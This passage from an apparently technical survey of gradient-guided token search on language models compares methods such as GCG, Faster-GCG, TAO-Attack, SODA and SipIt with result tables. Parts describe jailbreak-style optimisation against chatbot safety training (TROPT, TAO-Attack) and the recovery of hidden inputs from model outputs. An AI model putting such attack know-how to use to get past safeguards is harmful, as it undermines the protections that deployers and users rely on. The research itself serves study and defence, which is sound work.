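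The blind baseline removes the exact evaluation along with the gradient, as Ciosek and colleagues point out, so it shows only that arbitrary tokens rarely work, not how much the gradient contributes. The predictor learned from true gradients and still carries some of their information. Wang and colleagues' random search is the more relevant comparison because it removes the gradient and keeps the evaluation. Together with the 2023 results, it suggests that exact evaluation of many candidates accounts for much of the success that researchers have credited to the gradient, though the gradient still makes a clear difference on a difficult model.

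### When random prompts are good enough

For some tasks, a search doesn't need to improve a prompt step by step. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied separators, the short pieces of text between an input and the model's answer, such as the "Answer:" a person might write. They drew 160 random strings of tokens from the vocabulary, scored each on 64 labelled examples, and kept the best.

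They compared this with OPRO, in which a language model reads earlier prompts and their scores and proposes new ones. The table gives average accuracy over nine text classification tasks for five of the eight models:

| Model | "Answer:" | Best of 160 random strings | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.5% | 62.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50.3% | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4% | 75.5% | 76.8% |
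| Llama 2 7B | 68.8% | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% |

Across all the models, Lu and colleagues found a difference of less than 1% between random strings and such self-optimised prompts. Good separators are evidently common. On news topics, a single random string beat "Answer:" 37% of the time with GPT-2 Large, 71% with GPT-2 XL and 21% with Llama 2 7B Chat. At a rate of 40%, ten random strings would include at least one that beat "Answer:" more than 99% of the time.

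Most of the improvement here also came from selection. With GPT-2 XL, the random string that worked best on one task was on average no better than "Answer:" across all nine tasks, so the strings had no general advantage. They also didn't need to be related to the task. Separators that Lu and colleagues had language models write after seeing examples of the task scored only about 1% higher than random tokens.

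The study didn't include a gradient-based search, but Wen and colleagues' results for PEZ allow a rough comparison. On news topics with GPT-2 Large, PEZ reached 77.1%, and the best of 160 random strings reached 72.2%. On film reviews, the figures were 88.1% and 80.6%. The two studies used different prompt formats and test examples, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If it is real, optimisation helps, but random sampling alone provides a good part of the improvement over a plain prompt.

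These classification tasks are easier because a prompt only has to make the model choose the right label more often. Making the model produce one exact string of 16 tokens is much harder. Random prompts would almost never do it, and a search has to reach the solution through many small improvements. Gradients can therefore look unnecessary in an experiment on classification but essential in one on exact strings.

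### Comparisons with equal computation

Developers of new search methods often claim that their methods beat older ones, but they test them with different models, losses and computing budgets. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) re-implemented more than 15 methods in one framework so that researchers can change the search method and keep everything else the same. They compared 14 of these methods, with equal computation, on overcoming a chatbot's safety training. They report that some little-used methods outperform the current defaults.

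Giving each method equal computation is especially important when judging gradients, because the time spent on a backward pass could be used to test more candidates. The comparison includes methods that follow gradients from token to token, methods that optimise free vectors, and methods that only query the loss. Adaptive attackers, who adjust their approach to a particular defence, now also use gradient-free methods such as random search and genetic algorithms.

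## Experiments that keep the search close to known tokens

The swap estimate is most reliable over short distances, so a search might do better if it preferred tokens near those it has already tried. Early programs for fooling text classifiers replaced words with their nearest neighbours, but they did so to preserve the text's meaning. More recent methods for language models stay close to known tokens to make the gradient more accurate, so they test more directly whether nearness helps a search.

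### Nearest neighbours as synonyms

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews without using its gradients. Their program picked a word from a review, looked up its nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors and dropped those that didn't fit the sentence. It kept the remaining word that most raised the probability of the wrong classification. It then combined the most successful edited reviews and repeated the process over several generations. The program reversed the classification of 97% of the reviews.

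TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Di Jin and colleagues, 2019), deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier relies on it, then tries to replace the words, starting with the most important. For each word, it considers up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and keeps only those that are the same part of speech and leave the meaning of the sentence much the same.

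With at most 50 candidates per word, a program can test all the single-word swaps. A 100-word review has at most 5,000 of them, compared with 5 million if any of 50,000 words could go in each position. Any rule that left 50 candidates per word would save as much work, but the two teams chose neighbours because an attack only counts if a human reader would still give the review its original label.

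Ordinary word vectors are bad at guaranteeing this, because opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" occur in similar contexts and are often neighbours. Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues addressed the problem in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016), and both attacks used their method. Counter-fitting starts from finished vectors and adjusts them with lists of synonyms and antonyms. Writing d for 1 minus the cosine similarity, it minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

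$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max(0,\, 1 - d'_{uv}) \;+\; \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d'_{uv} \;+\; \sum_{\text{old neighbours}} \max(0,\, d'_{uv} - d_{uv})$$

Here $d_{uv}$ is the distance between words u and v before the adjustment, and $d'_{uv}$ is the distance after it. The first penalty pushes antonyms apart until they are at right angles, and the second pulls synonyms together. The third keeps other neighbours from moving apart, so that words missing from the lists keep most of their old neighbours. If "cheap" and "expensive" start with a cosine similarity of 0.7, the pair adds 0.7 to the first sum, and it adds nothing once the similarity falls to zero.

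Counter-fitting makes distances in an embedding table reflect meaning more closely, but doesn't make it easier to change a classifier's output. Replacing "cheap" with "expensive" is one of the most effective swaps available, and counter-fitting is designed to rule it out. Restricting the search to close synonyms makes it harder, as HotFlip's low success rate with similar words suggested. The high success rates of later attacks show that the classifiers were fragile even under this restriction, but not that closeness helped the search.

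### GlitchMiner's local search

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient to find glitch tokens, another name for under-trained tokens, and this is its only reason for staying close to known tokens. It counts a token as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it under three differently worded prompts. For example, Llama 2 7B Chat responded with "hello world" when asked to repeat "Mediabestanden", the Dutch for "media files".

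The method assumes that a model is unsure what to write when it has to repeat such a token. It measures this uncertainty by the entropy of the model's prediction at the point where the repeated token should appear:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid h(t)) \log p(v \mid h(t))$$

In this formula, h(t) is the prompt with token t inserted and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of its next token and 4.6 if it spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens. Measuring H(t) for a whole vocabulary would take one forward pass per token, so GlitchMiner uses the gradient to decide which tokens to test:

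1. Take a starting token, called the pivot, and find its 32 nearest neighbours among the tokens not yet tested.
2. Estimate the entropy of each neighbour from the entropy and gradient at the pivot.
3. Test the 8 neighbours with the highest estimates, and record any that the model can't repeat.
4. Make the one with the highest true entropy the new pivot, and start again.

The second step uses the swap estimate, with entropy in place of the loss. Wu and colleagues argue that AutoPrompt and GCG need large batches of candidates because they apply this estimate to tokens far from the current one, where it is inaccurate. If they are right, a search limited to nearby tokens should need far fewer tests.

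They compared GlitchMiner with two other methods on ten models. One was Land and Bartolo's, which ranks tokens by the length of their embeddings and needs no search at all. The other was GlitchHunter, from *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024). This is how many glitch tokens each method found among the first 2,000 tokens it proposed, for five of the models:

| Model | GlitchHunter | Embedding length | GlitchMiner |
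|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35 | 984 | 1,019 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Average of all ten | 83 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner found 10.7% more glitch tokens than ranking by embedding length did. Without Llama 2, this lead falls to about 7%. On Llama 3.1, ranking by length did better at first, finding 664 glitch tokens in the first thousand while GlitchMiner found 568. In the second thousand, it found only 271 more, while GlitchMiner found 596. Apparently the obvious glitch tokens have the shortest embeddings, and a search is more useful for finding the rest.

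### Accurate estimates or good company

Wu and colleagues tested the restriction by letting the search choose from the whole vocabulary. They report that detection dropped significantly, although they show the drop only in a chart. Enlarging the neighbourhood beyond 32 tokens also tended to reduce the number of glitch tokens found. They conclude that the estimate gets worse with distance, as the error bound suggests.

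Another explanation is that glitch tokens tend to be near other glitch tokens. If training leaves their embeddings close to their starting values, or pushes them all in the same direction, then the neighbours of one glitch token are good candidates whatever the gradient predicts. GlitchMiner moves to the token with the highest true entropy after each batch, so once it finds a group of glitch tokens, it will tend to stay there. Searching the whole vocabulary would lose this advantage as well as the accuracy of the gradient-based estimate.

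The effect of neighbourhood size doesn't show whether the method works because of the gradient or because the tokens it tests are close together. With 32 neighbours and 8 tests, the gradient is used only to choose which quarter of the neighbours to test. With 8 neighbours, the method would test all of them and the gradient would play no part. If smaller neighbourhoods work better, closeness alone may therefore explain part of the method's success. Wu and colleagues also found that starting from a random token worked about as well as starting from the shortest embedding, and that testing one token at a time was still effective. Both results fit either explanation. Testing 8 random tokens from each set of 32 neighbours would separate the two explanations, because it would keep the closeness and remove the gradient.

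GlitchHunter explicitly relies on this clustering. Wu and colleagues describe it as building a graph of the token embeddings, dividing the graph into clusters with a standard algorithm, and repeatedly testing and refining the clusters. Its poor results in the table may have more to do with how the comparison worked than with clustering itself. The comparison counted hits among the first 2,000 tokens, which favours methods that put their best candidates first, and a method that returns whole clusters is less likely to rank them this way. GlitchHunter found 40.9 glitch tokens on average in its first thousand and 42.1 in its second, so its ordering of tokens seems to have been nearly arbitrary.

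If clustering does explain much of GlitchMiner's success, then GlitchMiner shows that order in the embedding table can help a search even when that order isn't semantic. "Mediabestanden" and its neighbours may have nothing in common except that they rarely appeared in the model's training data. The clustering helps because tokens with the property the search is looking for lie near one another. For a different goal, the useful property could be meaning, spelling or frequency.

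### Faster-GCG's penalty on distance

In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) made a similar criticism of GCG itself. GCG ranks tokens by using the gradient to predict the effect of a swap, and they argued that the distances between tokens are too large for this to work well. They tested the ranking in a search for a single token. Every ten steps, they compared the order of the gradient's 64 top-ranked tokens with the order of those tokens' true losses. The agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

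Faster-GCG adds a penalty for distance to each token's score:

$$\text{score}(e') = g \cdot e' + \lambda\,\|e' - e\|$$

Lower scores are better, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 10, agreement with the true order rose to 0.285. This is a clear improvement, but the new ranking still accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the true one (0.285² ≈ 0.08).

In the two-dimensional example from the discussion of the error bound, a near token at (0.4, 0.1) would lower the loss, while two far tokens, at (1.5, 1.0) and (3, 0.1), have better estimates but would raise it. With the penalty, the near token ranks first once λ is above about 1.004. At λ = 0.9, it ranks above the token at (1.5, 1.0) but below the one at (3, 0.1), which lies almost exactly in the direction of steepest descent.

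Li and colleagues made two other changes. GCG draws candidates from its shortlist with equal probability, whereas Faster-GCG draws highly ranked ones more often. In a shortlist of 32 tokens, the top five get about 84% of the draws in Faster-GCG, compared with 16% in GCG. Faster-GCG also keeps a record of every prompt it has tested, so it never tests one twice. In GCG, about 6% of evaluations were repeats.

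The first version of the paper, from October 2024, always tested the highest-ranked candidates and claimed to beat GCG with a tenth of the computation. The latest version, from 2026, adds newer models and chooses which candidates to test partly at random. On Llama 2, this new rule gave an average loss of 0.268, compared with 0.292 for always testing the top candidates.

To separate the three changes, Li and colleagues removed them in turn, again on Llama 2, with 100 targets and 32,000 evaluations each:

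| Distance penalty | Prefers high ranks | Skips repeats | Loss reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.350 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.309 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.347 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.563 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.268 |

The third and fifth rows differ only in the penalty, so comparing them gives the cleanest measure of its effect. Adding the penalty lowered the loss from 0.347 to 0.268. Li and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 0.006 for an average over 100 targets, based on three repeated runs of a related version of the method. Judging by that estimate, the drop is much larger than chance would explain.

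The second row is harder to interpret. In the published pseudocode, the gradient alone chooses the 32 tokens on each shortlist, and the penalty only changes their order, which should have no effect if the search then draws from the list with equal probability. The fall from 0.350 to 0.309 would then have to come from skipping repeats, unless the actual program applies the penalty earlier than the pseudocode does. If it does come from skipping repeats, preferring high ranks made the search worse with the gradient's own ranking (0.347) and better with the corrected one (0.268). This makes sense, since preferring high ranks should help only if the ranking is informative.

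The fourth row, where only the record of tested prompts is missing, has the worst result. A search that picks mostly from the top of its list will probably propose the same few swaps repeatedly. It also always accepts the best swap in each batch, even when the loss goes up, so it can cycle through the same prompts. The record prevents this, and it evidently matters much more for Faster-GCG than for GCG.

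Strengthening the penalty lowered the loss at first, from 0.347 with no penalty to 0.317 at λ = 3 and 0.268 at λ = 10, but the loss rose to 0.307 at λ = 30. A very strong penalty makes the search choose tokens mainly because they are close, and a close token can change the loss only slightly unless the loss is steep.

The penalty also matters much less when a search can test more candidates. These are the losses on Llama 2 for two budgets:

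| Method | 32,000 evaluations | 256,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.350 | 0.247 |
| Faster-GCG | 0.268 | 0.244 |

Li and colleagues describe this as an eightfold gain in efficiency, because Faster-GCG with the small budget comes close to GCG with the large one. With the large budget, the two methods are almost equal. So in this experiment, preferring nearby tokens reduces the number of tests needed, but GCG finds prompts about as good without that preference.

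### Direction before distance

In TAO-Attack, Xu and colleagues filter candidates by direction and then sample them by predicted decrease. This rule is closely related to a distance penalty, because the cosine similarity used in the filter is the predicted decrease divided by the length of the move (and by the length of the gradient, which is the same for every candidate at a position). Li and colleagues subtract a penalty for distance instead of dividing by it. If all tokens were equally far from the current one, neither correction would change GCG's ranking.

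To test the rule separately from the rest of their method, Xu and colleagues compared three versions of the search on Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Version | Average iterations | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 702 | 55% |
| GCG, sampling by predicted decrease | 687 | 55% |
| Direction first, then predicted decrease | 620 | 65% |

The middle version uses the same sampling as the new rule but lacks its filter, so the filter accounts for the drop from 687 iterations to 620. Among targets that both versions reached, the filtered search also lowered the loss faster and with less variation between runs.

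The improvement is small, however. The success rates in the comparison are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the test used 20 targets. If so, the search succeeded on two more of them with the filter. If failed searches count as 1,000 iterations, the limit in a related experiment, successful ones took about 430 iterations on average without the filter and 415 with it. Changing the objective had a much larger effect. When Xu and colleagues used a different target text and added a penalty on unwanted continuations, the average fell from 620 iterations to 261.

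Li and colleagues later ran TAO-Attack alongside their own method on five models, with 32,000 evaluations per target. These are the average losses:

| Model | GCG | TAO-Attack | Faster-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.350 | 0.278 | 0.268 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.639 | 0.672 | 0.514 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.485 | 0.440 | 0.445 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.981 | 0.950 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.312 | 0.296 | 0.251 |

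Faster-GCG reached a loss 8% to 23% lower than GCG's on every model. It used the same λ throughout, so the benefit isn't limited to Llama 2, the model on which Li and colleagues compared settings. The comparison with TAO-Attack is less fair because TAO-Attack's search objective includes more than the probability of the target, which is all the loss in the table measures. The figures therefore can't show whether subtracting a penalty for distance works better than dividing by distance.

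### Closeness and length

Faster-GCG's results are still the best evidence that distances in a trained embedding table help a search that swaps tokens. Transforming an untied model's embeddings with the invertible matrix A would leave GCG's shortlists unchanged but alter Faster-GCG's ranking. Since the distance penalty helps, the distances produced by training must contain some information about which estimates are reliable.

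They may not do so by identifying neighbours, though. The squared distance between two embeddings is

$$\|e' - e\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + \|e'\|^2 - 2\,e \cdot e'.$$

The first term is the same for every candidate. If most candidates are nearly at right angles to the current token, the last term is close to zero, and the distance depends mainly on the candidate's length. For example, if the current embedding has length 1, an unrelated token of length 1 at right angles to it is 1.41 away, while a related token of length 1.5 with a cosine similarity of 0.3 is 1.53 away. The penalty therefore ranks the related token behind the unrelated one.

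The penalty could therefore work mostly by lowering the rank of tokens with long embeddings, which the swap estimate tends to rank too high. Land and Bartolo found that in OLMo an embedding's length is also related to how often the token occurred in training, so the penalty might be favouring tokens of a certain frequency. Comparing it with a penalty on only the candidate's length would show how much of the benefit comes from closeness to the current token.

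None of these studies varies meaning while holding distance constant. GlitchMiner's neighbourhoods and Faster-GCG's penalty treat "cops" and "acebook" alike if they are equally far from the current token. A direct test could compare the swap estimate's errors across pairs of tokens that are the same distance apart, some related in meaning and others related only in spelling or not at all. Smaller errors for the pairs related in meaning would be the first evidence that semantic coherence makes gradients more reliable, while equal errors would mean that only distance matters. Either result would also need to fit *ADAPT*'s finding that many useful swaps rank too low on the gradient's list for GCG to try, since a more accurate ranking of the top tokens can't recover those swaps.

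## Searches used to elicit knowledge, behaviour and hidden inputs

Rumbelow and Watkins wanted prompt search to be a tool for studying models. Researchers have since used it to find text that activates part of a network, prompts that lead to a certain kind of output, and the exact input that produced a given output. It is easy to tell how well a search for the exact input works because there is one right answer, whereas in the other two cases nobody knows in advance how good the best prompt is.

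### Text that activates a neuron

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to adapt feature visualisation from images to BERT. They chose a neuron and started the search from one of the ten sentences in a large collection that activated it most. They represented each position that the search could change as a Gumbel-softmax mixture of tokens, and gradually lowered the temperature to push each mixture towards a single token.

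At every step, they also computed the activation of the sentence formed by taking the highest-weighted token from each mixture. The mixtures reached high activations early, but the actual tokens reached similar activations only as the temperature fell. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570. Other runs often failed to return even to the starting sentence's activation.

When the search could change only one word, Bäuerle and Wexler tested every token in that position to see what the search had missed. In one sentence, the best token was "hands", but it had a very low weight in the mixture, and the search ended up choosing between three word endings ("pile", "gas" and "gles"), none of which activated the neuron much. How useful a token seems in a mixture can therefore be a bad guide to how useful it is alone.

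Another neuron responded strongly to "for". None of the neighbours of "for" that the two displayed was among the thirty tokens that activated the neuron most. If that is typical, a search that gets close to the right token can't tell that it is close, however coherent the neighbourhood is. This is only one word and one neuron, but it shows directly that related tokens can behave differently under a particular objective. A single neuron may also have been a poor target, since *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) concludes that single neurons in BERT don't represent clear-cut units such as words.

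The same method worked better when the target was the activity of a whole layer in response to a known sentence. Starting from a random sentence, it recovered many of the original words, especially from early layers. From some layers, it found related words instead, such as "interests" for "duties", "reflect" for "include" and "venues" for "sites", which is good enough for a rough reconstruction but not an exact one.

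### Fluent dreaming

*ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding text that activates chosen features, reports that other searches over mixtures or free vectors had partial success on smaller models. Methods that only query a model produce more natural text but can't directly target its internal activity.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, returned to actual tokens and used the swap estimate. They maximised

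$$f(x) - \lambda\,C(x),$$

where f(x) is the activation and C(x) is the average of −log p over the tokens of the prompt, according to the model itself. Fluent text has a low C. Since they couldn't tell in advance how much fluency a given neuron would allow, their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps eight prompts with eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. At each step, it makes 32 variants of every prompt by swapping in tokens from the gradient's top 512, evaluates them all exactly, and keeps the best one for each λ. With a single prompt and λ = 0, EPO is the same as GCG.

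In one test on Pythia-12B, an open model, the researchers searched for 12-token prompts that would make "dog" the most likely next token. They banned prompts containing "dog" because the search otherwise tended to repeat the word. The prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" made "dog" about 2.6 times as likely as the next most likely token. Its perplexity, $e^{C}$, was 91, within the normal range for 12 tokens of real text. A jumble of fragments beginning with "canine" made "dog" about 100 times as likely, but had a perplexity of 18,840.

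For one neuron in the tenth layer, nearly all the prompts with an activation above 5 contained phrases such as "for example", "i.e." or the Spanish "ejemplo". The EPO search also showed that the neuron responded to the misspelling "exmaple" and responded strongly to combinations such as "ie for example". Such combinations are rare in ordinary text, so a dataset search would probably miss them. At the same level of fluency as typical text, EPO's highest activations were 1 to 1.5 units above the highest from 500 million tokens of real text.

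But the result depended heavily on the random start. Over 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Below an activation of 5, the neuron responded to many unrelated prompts, so the worst run alone would not have revealed the pattern.

Thompson and colleagues attribute this partly to swapping one token at a time. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing only one breaks the word and makes the prompt less fluent, even if replacing both would improve it. The gradient can't help, because the first swap does make the prompt worse.

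They also ran EPO on 350 directions chosen at random in the model's internal space. Without a limit on C, its prompts aligned the model's activity with these directions better than any text in a 100-million-token sample. With C below 6, the real text did slightly better. A search can thus strongly activate a direction that nobody has reason to think is meaningful, so high activation alone doesn't show that the direction represents a concept. Prompts for features with a known pattern are more informative. In *ADAPT*, the prompts that produced higher activations than any in the reference data were overwhelmingly interpretable to the raters.

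### Auditing for a kind of output

An auditor may want to know whether a model ever responds to French with English, without caring which French words or which English ones. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, search for the prompt x and the output o together. They maximise

$$\phi(x,o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x),$$

where φ scores how well the pair fits the description, for example by how French the prompt is and how English the output is. The second term favours outputs that the model would really produce. At the end, they run the model on the prompt and check that its most likely continuation is exactly o.

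Their method, ARCA, changes one token at a time, in the prompt or the output. Output tokens cause a difficulty for the swap estimate. Suppose the output has three tokens and the search wants to replace the second with v. The log-probability then has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\log p(o_1 \mid x) + \log p(v \mid x, o_1)}_{\text{computed exactly}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log p(o_3 \mid x, o_1, v)}_{\text{estimated}}$$

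The middle part is how likely v is to come next. It doesn't depend on v's input embedding, so the gradient at that embedding doesn't include it. For the last output token, this gradient of log p(o | x) is zero. But a single forward pass gives the probability of every possible v, so ARCA can compute this part exactly for the whole vocabulary. It uses a linear estimate only for the last part, where v is an input, and for φ. ARCA then adds the parts, shortlists the best tokens and tests those exactly.

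ARCA also computes the linear estimate differently from AutoPrompt and GCG. It takes gradients with k random tokens in the position and averages them:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_v \cdot g(v_j)$$

Here $e_v$ is the embedding of v and $g(v_j)$ is the gradient with $v_j$ in place. If the objective were quadratic, this average would equal the gradient at the average of the random tokens, which is close to the centroid of the embedding table when k is large. In GPT-J, a typical token is about 1.4 times as far from another token as from the centroid, so starting from the centroid would roughly halve the error bound.

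A test with fixed outputs isolates this change. Jones and colleagues looked for prompts that would make a model complete the text with the name of each of the 100 US senators of October 2022. They ran each search five times per name, and the prompt could not share tokens with the name. These are the success rates averaged over prompt lengths:

| Model and allowed tokens | AutoPrompt | ARCA |
|---|---|---|
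| GPT-2 Large, any | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-2 Large, lowercase only | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J, any | 50% | 58% |
| GPT-J, lowercase only | 26% | 41% |

GBDA never exceeded 5%. The output was fixed, so the exact part of the split played no role, and Jones and colleagues attribute ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt to averaging. The exact part became essential when the search also had to find the output. ARCA then found innocuous prompts with toxic completions and French prompts with English completions, while AutoPrompt found neither.

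Some of the prompts found for senators' names exposed factual errors. GPT-2 continued "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas. Running the prompt confirms that the model makes this mistake, but not that the mistake is common. The search looked for any prompt that leads to "John Cornyn", so it was bound to favour unusual wordings that happen to work.

A search can also find text that scores well but isn't what the auditor is looking for. When Jones and colleagues used a neural network to score toxicity in the objective, the search found text that the network misclassified, so they replaced it with a simpler score that adds up a fixed value for each token.

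### Recovering an exact input

An audit like this accepts any prompt that works. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) also accepts any working prompt, but it trains a language model to write the prompts and can target a described behaviour as well as a fixed string. Recovering the input that produced a given output is stricter because it requires the original input, which can be identified only if different inputs produce different outputs.

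Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for a standard transformer with random starting weights, the probability that two different prompts have exactly the same final internal vector after training is zero. The proof relies on the network being built from smooth functions, for which exact coincidences are infinitely rare. They also compared the vectors for 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model they tested.

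A model built by hand so that two tokens have identical embeddings would be an exception, because no search could tell which of the two was in the prompt. Training doesn't make embeddings identical, but the example suggests that semantic coherence could make exact recovery harder, because the closer two tokens' embeddings are, the less the output depends on which one was in the prompt.

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their result into a search called SipIt, for someone who has the internal vectors at every position of one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces it, then moves on to the second position. A 20-token GPT-2 prompt takes at most 20 × 50,257, or about a million, tests, compared with $50{,}257^{20}$ for a blind search over whole prompts. This is how it did on 100 such prompts:

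| Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SipIt, gradient-guided order | 100% | 28 seconds |
| SipIt, random order | 100% | 3,890 seconds |
| PEZ | 0% | 6,133 seconds |

SipIt also succeeds when it tries tokens in random order, so its success comes from solving one position at a time. Using the gradient to order the tokens makes it 139 times as fast. In compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, SipIt found the right token after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average. This ranking is far better than the near-random one Wang and colleagues measured, possibly because SipIt already has every earlier token and a target vector that only the right token can match exactly.

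Skapars and colleagues' version of the problem is harder, because their search sees only the output. Their method, SODA, gives each position a mixture of tokens, with weights from a softmax over adjustable scores. At each step it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss and adjust the scores.
2. Shrink all the scores towards zero.
3. Take the top token at every position and compute the true loss of that prompt.
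4. Stop if the loss is zero.

It also clears the optimiser's memory of past gradients every 50 steps or so, and starts again from random scores every 1,500. Skapars and colleagues tested it on 1,000 random token sequences of each length, given the full logits, and allowed up to 100,000 steps. These are the percentages it recovered exactly:

| Model | 1 token | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
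| TinyStories 33M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 95.9 | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | 99.9 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 76.2 | 12.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 71.4 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99.9 | 96.2 | 87.2 | 35.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 100.0 | 99.6 | 74.1 | 14.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Lengthening the input from 6 to 10 tokens multiplies the number of possible inputs for TinyStories by 6 × 10¹⁸, but the success rate falls only from 95.9% to 13.6%. GPT-2 XL is about as easy to invert as GPT-2 Small, which has far fewer parameters. The Qwen models are harder to invert, which may be because their vocabulary is three times as large, but they also differ from the other models in many other ways.

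SODA recovered sentences more often than random tokens. On TinyStories, it recovered 95.7% of inputs from children's stories like those the model had learned from, 87.6% of inputs from Reddit comments and 79.5% of random sequences. With 100 different starting points, it recovered some sentences of up to 17 tokens.

### Search methods with a known right answer

Because the right answer is known, this task allows an unusually clean comparison of search methods. Skapars and colleagues gave each method the same objective and tried to match the search methods' computing time. The results are for random sequences of 1 to 10 tokens on TinyStories:

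| Method | Exact, from logits | Tokens right, from logits | Exact, from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 83.8% | 3.6% |
| PIA | 19.7% | 30.6% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 17.7% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 29.1% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 15.9% | 1.6% |
| Trained inversion model | 3.9% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

"From logits" means the full logits for one output token, and "from text" means 25 output tokens without scores. With logits, the methods that adjust mixtures or free vectors did best, and PEZ narrowly beat GCG. With text alone, GCG and ARCA overtook PEZ and PIA. The ranking of search methods therefore depends on how much information the target contains, which may explain why GCG beat PEZ so easily when the aim was to produce a string.

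PIA is the closest to the kind of search that Rumbelow and Watkins described. It adjusts free vectors with a penalty on the distance to the nearest token embedding, then tries replacement tokens at each position, starting with the nearest. A plain search over free vectors without a penalty recovered 24.6%, more than PIA. The two searches used different optimisers, so this isn't a fair test of the penalty, but it provides no evidence that staying close to token embeddings made recovery possible.

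Mixtures without SODA's other features recovered only 23.4%, so the switch from free vectors to mixtures was not what made SODA work. Success fell from 79.5% to 20.0% without the shrinking of the scores, and to 44.2% without the clearing and restarts. Shrinking may help by letting the search return to tokens it has nearly ruled out, which BERT's search failed to do with "hands".

A search over free vectors could match the output here without recovering the right tokens. In TinyStories, all the logits for one output token come from a single vector of 768 numbers. Ten free input vectors have 7,680 numbers, so infinitely many soft prompts could produce the same logits, although only one sequence of tokens does.

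Even among hard prompts, many different inputs can produce the same output text. When Skapars and colleagues used one output token and inputs of up to three tokens, 98.2% of the inputs that SODA accepted as solutions were not the original. With 50 output tokens, none of its accepted solutions were wrong. An earlier paper from the same group, *Was it Slander?* (2024), tried to recover inputs from text with a genetic search, but the search was ineffective at finding exact inputs.

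### A setting where every prompt can be tested

*Elicitation without Backpropagation*, from July 2026, tests prompt search on very small transformers whose only tokens are 0 and 1. The researchers trained one model on coin flips, using a coin with a new random bias for each sequence, so the model had to estimate the bias from the flips so far. A prompt of mostly 1s therefore makes it predict more 1s. They trained the other model on sequences from a two-state Markov chain, in which each symbol's probability depends on the symbol before it.

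Their method, Posterior Prefix Tuning (PPT), looks for a prompt that makes the model infer the right coin. It begins by letting the model write 5,000 sequences of 2,000 symbols without a prompt, and reads the bias of a coin off each. For a prompt of m symbols, each a 1 with probability α, it then weights a coin of bias p by

$$\big[\alpha p + (1-\alpha)(1-p)\big]^m.$$

With α = 0.9 and m = 6, a coin with a bias of 0.9 gets about 19 times the weight of a fair coin. PPT adjusts α until the weighted coins produce the wanted output as often as possible, then rounds to an actual prompt by choosing how many 1s to include. The optimisation never calls the transformer or uses embeddings, and the rounding uses symbol frequencies instead of distances between vectors.

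PPT depends on knowing what kind of hidden cause the model infers, which is known here by design. The researchers say real-world transformers fit this assumption loosely at best, so PPT is not yet competitive with GCG on ordinary models.

The small setting has only 64 possible six-symbol prompts, so the researchers could score them all and see how close each search came to the best one. On the coin model, GCG and PPT both found the best prompt for every target distribution. On the Markov model, GCG's prompts had an average rank between 5 and 16 out of 64, while PPT's mostly ranked between 1 and 3.

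A vocabulary of two symbols can't contain clusters of related tokens, so semantic coherence can't explain GCG's success on the coin model. Its failures on the Markov model probably occurred because it gets stuck when two symbols would have to change together, as EPO does with two-token words.

### What a failed search means

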